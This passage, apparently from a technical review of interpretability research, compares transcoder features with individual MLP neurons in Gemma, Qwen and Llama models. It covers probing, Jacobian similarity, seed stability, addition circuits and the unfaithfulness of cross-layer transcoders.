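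KL divergence also varies greatly between transcoders, so how well neurons compare depends a lot on which transcoder one picks. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder trained by Shabalin and Piotrowski had a KL divergence of 0.77, while the sparser public one from Gemma Scope 2 had 4.59. Their FVUs were similar, at 0.166 and 0.156, although the Gemma Scope 2 figure was measured against a normalised version of the output.

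The replacement score measures how much of the traced influence avoids error terms. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher on it than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active features per token, but the TopK transcoders did not.

Neurons can still help trace behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the distress that Gemma 3 27B expressed after users repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. They selected 41 neurons and multiplied their output vectors by −4. The share of conversations that a language model rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general tests stayed the same. They did not try the same edit with random neurons or transcoder features.

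### Sorting and probing

The sorting test measures whether a feature's activations have a recognisable theme. Claude Haiku 4.5 sees ten excerpts for each of two features and has to decide which feature produced a new excerpt. Sign-split neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each feature's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

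This fits the earlier description scores and suggests that the weaker activations mix several themes. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped the activations of each of 50 neurons into clusters according to which other neurons were active. A language model could tell two clusters of the same neuron apart in 93% of trials. These neurons are therefore polysemantic, though a list of their peak activations may not show it.

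The probing test used 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, code and factual recall. For each task, it measured one chosen feature's AUC, the probability that the feature ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons outperformed the learned dictionary in all nine comparisons. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for the transcoder, and neurons scored higher on 70 tasks and lower on 18.

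The tasks where transcoders won all involved detecting bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". Half the examples contained the pair, and half contained only one of its words in the relevant position. Neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, which would normally suggest that they represent these pairs well.

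They then looked at the single text that most strongly activated each chosen feature or neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A neuron can evidently give a useful signal about "social security" without detecting it specifically. This is good evidence that transcoders isolate some concepts that individual neurons do not, and it weakens the case for neurons based on the probing results.

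Transcoders do not always have this advantage, however. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder found the right pair only 2.6% of the time, while one with a Matryoshka objective, which trains smaller subsets of the dictionary to work on their own, reached 21.7%. Neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 20.1% without any transcoder. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons per layer, and each expert processes only some of the tokens, so their neurons may be able to specialise more.

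### Features that match one neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main finding is that many transcoder features closely resemble individual neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it matches a neuron at both input and output. Its encoder vector must have a cosine similarity above a threshold with one of the neuron's effective encoders, and its decoder vector must have a cosine similarity above the same threshold with the neuron's output vector, after allowing for sign. They mostly use a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, and matches this close would essentially never happen by chance.

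The table shows how common neuron features are in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. The expected share is the fraction of the dictionary that neuron features would make up if each sign of each neuron had exactly one feature.

| Model | Expected share | Share of dictionary, one layer, 0.6 | Share of activations, one layer, 0.6 | Share of dictionary, second half, 0.7 | Share of activations, second half, 0.7 |
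|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7% | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

The headline figures of 57.9% to 82.8% of activations are for a single layer, two-thirds of the way through each model, and use the lower threshold. With the higher threshold, the average share over the second half of the layers is 43% to 55% and does not rise steadily with model size. In both cases, neuron features account for a far larger share of activations than of the dictionary, because they activate more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size mostly because larger models have more neurons, while all four transcoders have the same width.

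A cosine of 0.6 still leaves 64% of a vector's squared length in other directions, so these features may not behave like their neurons. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, every decoder matched a neuron with a cosine of at least 0.8, but the encoder cosines varied. Where the encoder cosine was above 0.85, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly when the feature was active, with a median AUC of 0.998. Where it was between 0.3 and 0.5, the median was only 0.61. Matching both vectors is a much better test than matching decoders alone, as Ye and colleagues did.

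A feature can match a neuron well without copying it exactly. In layer 22, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest. The transcoder may be picking out a clearer part of the neuron's activity, or it may have a higher threshold.

The matching is much less complete in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most 33% of the features in the first third of any model tested. In the last third, they made up at least 40% in every model except Llama 3.2 1B (about 38%). Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. If so, replacing transcoders with neurons would lose the most in those layers.

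The shortage of transcoder features in mixture-of-experts models also limits how many neurons can be matched. In layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, neuron features made up 15.8% of a transcoder with ordinary initialisation but covered only 25.6% of the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules them out for most mixture-of-experts models.

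### Matching the layer's slopes

A transcoder can predict a layer's output well without computing it in the same way. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a gated layer, it is the sum over all neurons of each neuron's output vector times the gradient of its activation. For a transcoder, it is the sum over active features of each feature's decoder vector times its encoder vector. They flatten each matrix into a vector and take the cosine between the two.

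In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's Jacobian. The neuron features alone matched this, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma models, pruning the layer's neurons to match the transcoders' number of active features per token gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than those of the full transcoders.

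The pruned neurons have a built-in advantage, because their terms come directly from the layer's Jacobian. The low score for the other features is more informative, because combining several neurons would not by itself produce it. Suppose n neurons with perpendicular vectors contribute equally to the Jacobian. A feature that copies one of them has a cosine of 1/√n with the total, and so does a feature that reads the sum of their encoders and writes the sum of their output vectors. If non-neuron features were mostly combinations of this kind, they should score about as well as neuron features.

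The score is likely low because many of them read a signal that merely accompanies the one the layer uses. If two signals nearly always occur together in the training text, a transcoder can predict the output from either one. An edit that changes only one of the signals would then affect the transcoder and the original layer differently.

Still, 0.05 is far from chance, since two random matrices of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.0004. The test covers only small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well the features predict the effects of larger interventions, which researchers often want to know.

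### Retraining with another seed

Features that reflect the model should reappear in a transcoder trained from a different random seed. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as stable if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other transcoder.

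| Activation function | Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the TopK transcoders, most neuron features were stable, and enlarging the dictionary added few stable features. Neuron features made up 78% of the stable features with a dictionary of 32,000 features, 62% with 256,000 and 48% with a million.

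With JumpReLU, by contrast, at least 54,000 of the stable features, or about four in five, match no single neuron. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge this large stable group in their limitations but do not explain it. The result matters because Gemma Scope 2, the source of their most striking figures, also uses JumpReLU.

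A similar difference appears in how far features move during training. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of features that matched a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features' encoders had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, and some had barely moved, so these features seem partly left over from the random initialization. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were still active had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

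If features tend to stay near where they start, one can choose better starting points. Shabalin and Piotrowski use neuron initialisation, which starts each encoder at a randomly chosen neuron's effective encoder, plus a little noise, and sets the decoders to zero. In a TopK transcoder with about 256,000 features, this raised the share of encoders whose cosine similarity with some neuron exceeded 0.5 from 11% to 92%, and the share of decoders from 12% to 93%.

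The encoder figure mostly shows that training left the encoders close to their initial values. The decoder figure is stronger evidence, because the decoders started at zero and had to learn their directions. When a feature reads from the same direction as a neuron, training tends to make it write to the same direction too. But many of these matches are loose. In a sparser transcoder with the same initialisation, about 69% of features still failed the stricter test, which required a cosine above 0.6 for both the encoder and the decoder. That transcoder had slightly higher FVU than the ordinary one (0.209 against 0.195) but lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29).

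The method makes features easier to relate to neurons with little loss of accuracy. This does not show that ordinary transcoders had missed the true features, because a dictionary can evidently reach similar accuracy from very different starting points.

### Addition in Llama

Arithmetic is a test case with a known mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons write to a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream and respond to numbers at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. Setting them to zero reduced the model's addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

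Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in the larger Llama Scope transcoder that write to the same 16 dimensions. For 63 of these, the decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons, and on sums of two numbers these features mostly activated in the same patterns as the matching neurons. The other 24 matched less well, and only ten of them activated on the addition prompts at all.

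| Features whose contribution was removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 94.3% |
| the 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |

Removing only the 24 weaker matches had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. Their paper's main text attributes the drop in accuracy to 30.6% to the neuron features, but accuracy fell that far only when all 87 features were removed. Removing the 63 well-matched features lowered accuracy by 19 points, and removing the other 24 as well lowered it by another 45.

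The weaker matches therefore matter when the stronger ones are gone. The model may still be able to add with part of the signal missing, and fail only when both groups are removed. A feature that has no effect when removed alone can still carry information that the model uses.

Features that track a token's position within a line of text fit the neuron account better. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest such features followed a single neuron's response. A looser filter applied across all layers selected 142 such features, but only 27 were neuron features.

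### Features with no matching neuron

A feature that matches no single neuron may be an artefact, or it may represent several neurons acting together. If a feature's decoder is an equal mixture of n perpendicular output vectors, its cosine with each is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.58 for three. At a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, every such mixture of three or more neurons therefore counts as unmatched, even if it accurately describes what the layer computes.

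Shabalin and Piotrowski found a probable example when they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, but none of them represents red alone. One responds to both *red* and *transparent*, another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as *red*, *ted* and *teddy*.

One of their TopK transcoders had two features whose strongest activations were all on *red*, yet neither counted as a neuron feature. Their decoders were close to combinations of a few neurons' output vectors:

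| Feature | Cosine with the closest neuron | Cosine with a combination of four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 28197 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 29081 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Here the transcoder seems to have separated a meaning that the model spreads over several neurons. This is a single example from one transcoder, and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer showed only neuron features at this point in the circuit.

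The pattern may be more general. In a sparser TopK transcoder for the same layer, when a feature was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 strongest 64% of the time on average, and at least one of the next three closest was among them 77% of the time. By chance, a given neuron would be among them about 1% of the time. Features whose weights match no neuron may therefore still follow the activity of small groups of neurons. But these averages include neuron features, so a separate figure for the other features would be better evidence.

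Shabalin and Piotrowski's gated copies of a Gemma layer also show that a copy can reproduce a neuron's function without having a close match for that neuron. In the copy with a quarter as many neurons as the original layer, 9% of the original neurons had a close match in the weights under a fairly lenient test. For another 7%, the copy had no such match but reproduced at least 70% of the neuron's usual effect along its output direction. For example, one original neuron detected opening brackets. The copy reproduced its effect through neurons for dashes, commas and digits, each of which also served other purposes.

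Interpretable features do not settle whether transcoders find more than the neurons already show. Ye and colleagues judged 14 of the sampled transcoder features with no close neuron to be conceptual, compared with 8 of 50 neurons with no close feature. But they also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs can produce interpretable features even from a transformer with random weights. A dictionary can pick up patterns in the input text whether or not the model uses them.

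The most useful features to test are the stable JumpReLU features, of which there are at least 54,000. Researchers could express each one as a combination of a few neurons, edit it, and check whether the model responds as the transcoder predicts. Features that pass would provide information that a list of single neurons does not. The rest would reflect patterns in the text or a shared bias of the training method.

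### Cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers at once, can also depart from the original computation in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a small model of Boolean logic whose correct circuit was known. The transcoder could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. Its outputs matched the model's, but its circuit left out the intermediate steps.

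Sparsity penalties can encourage a transcoder to skip intermediate steps. In the Dallas example, an accurate description needs one feature for the step from Dallas to Texas and another for the step from Texas to Austin. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single early feature that reads *Dallas* and writes *Austin* directly to a later layer, which uses one fewer active feature. The resulting graph would give the right answer but would not show the role of Texas.

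Single-layer transcoders can learn a related shortcut. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, illustrates it with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU neurons per number compute this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the same list appears often in training, however, a transcoder can use fewer active features by having a single feature detect the whole list and output the memorised answer.

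Testing predictions on unfamiliar inputs would expose memorised answers, but accurate predictions would not guarantee that the steps are right. Discussing the cross-layer results, Lange gives the example of two models that multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so that no test of their answers could distinguish them.

The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. Lange and colleagues report that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. At least one of the circuits must then be wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

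Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron's, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly merges similar computations by neurons in several layers would probably also not match any one neuron in the first of those layers. Cutting a feature's connection to a later layer and comparing the result with an edit to the original neurons there would help distinguish these explanations.
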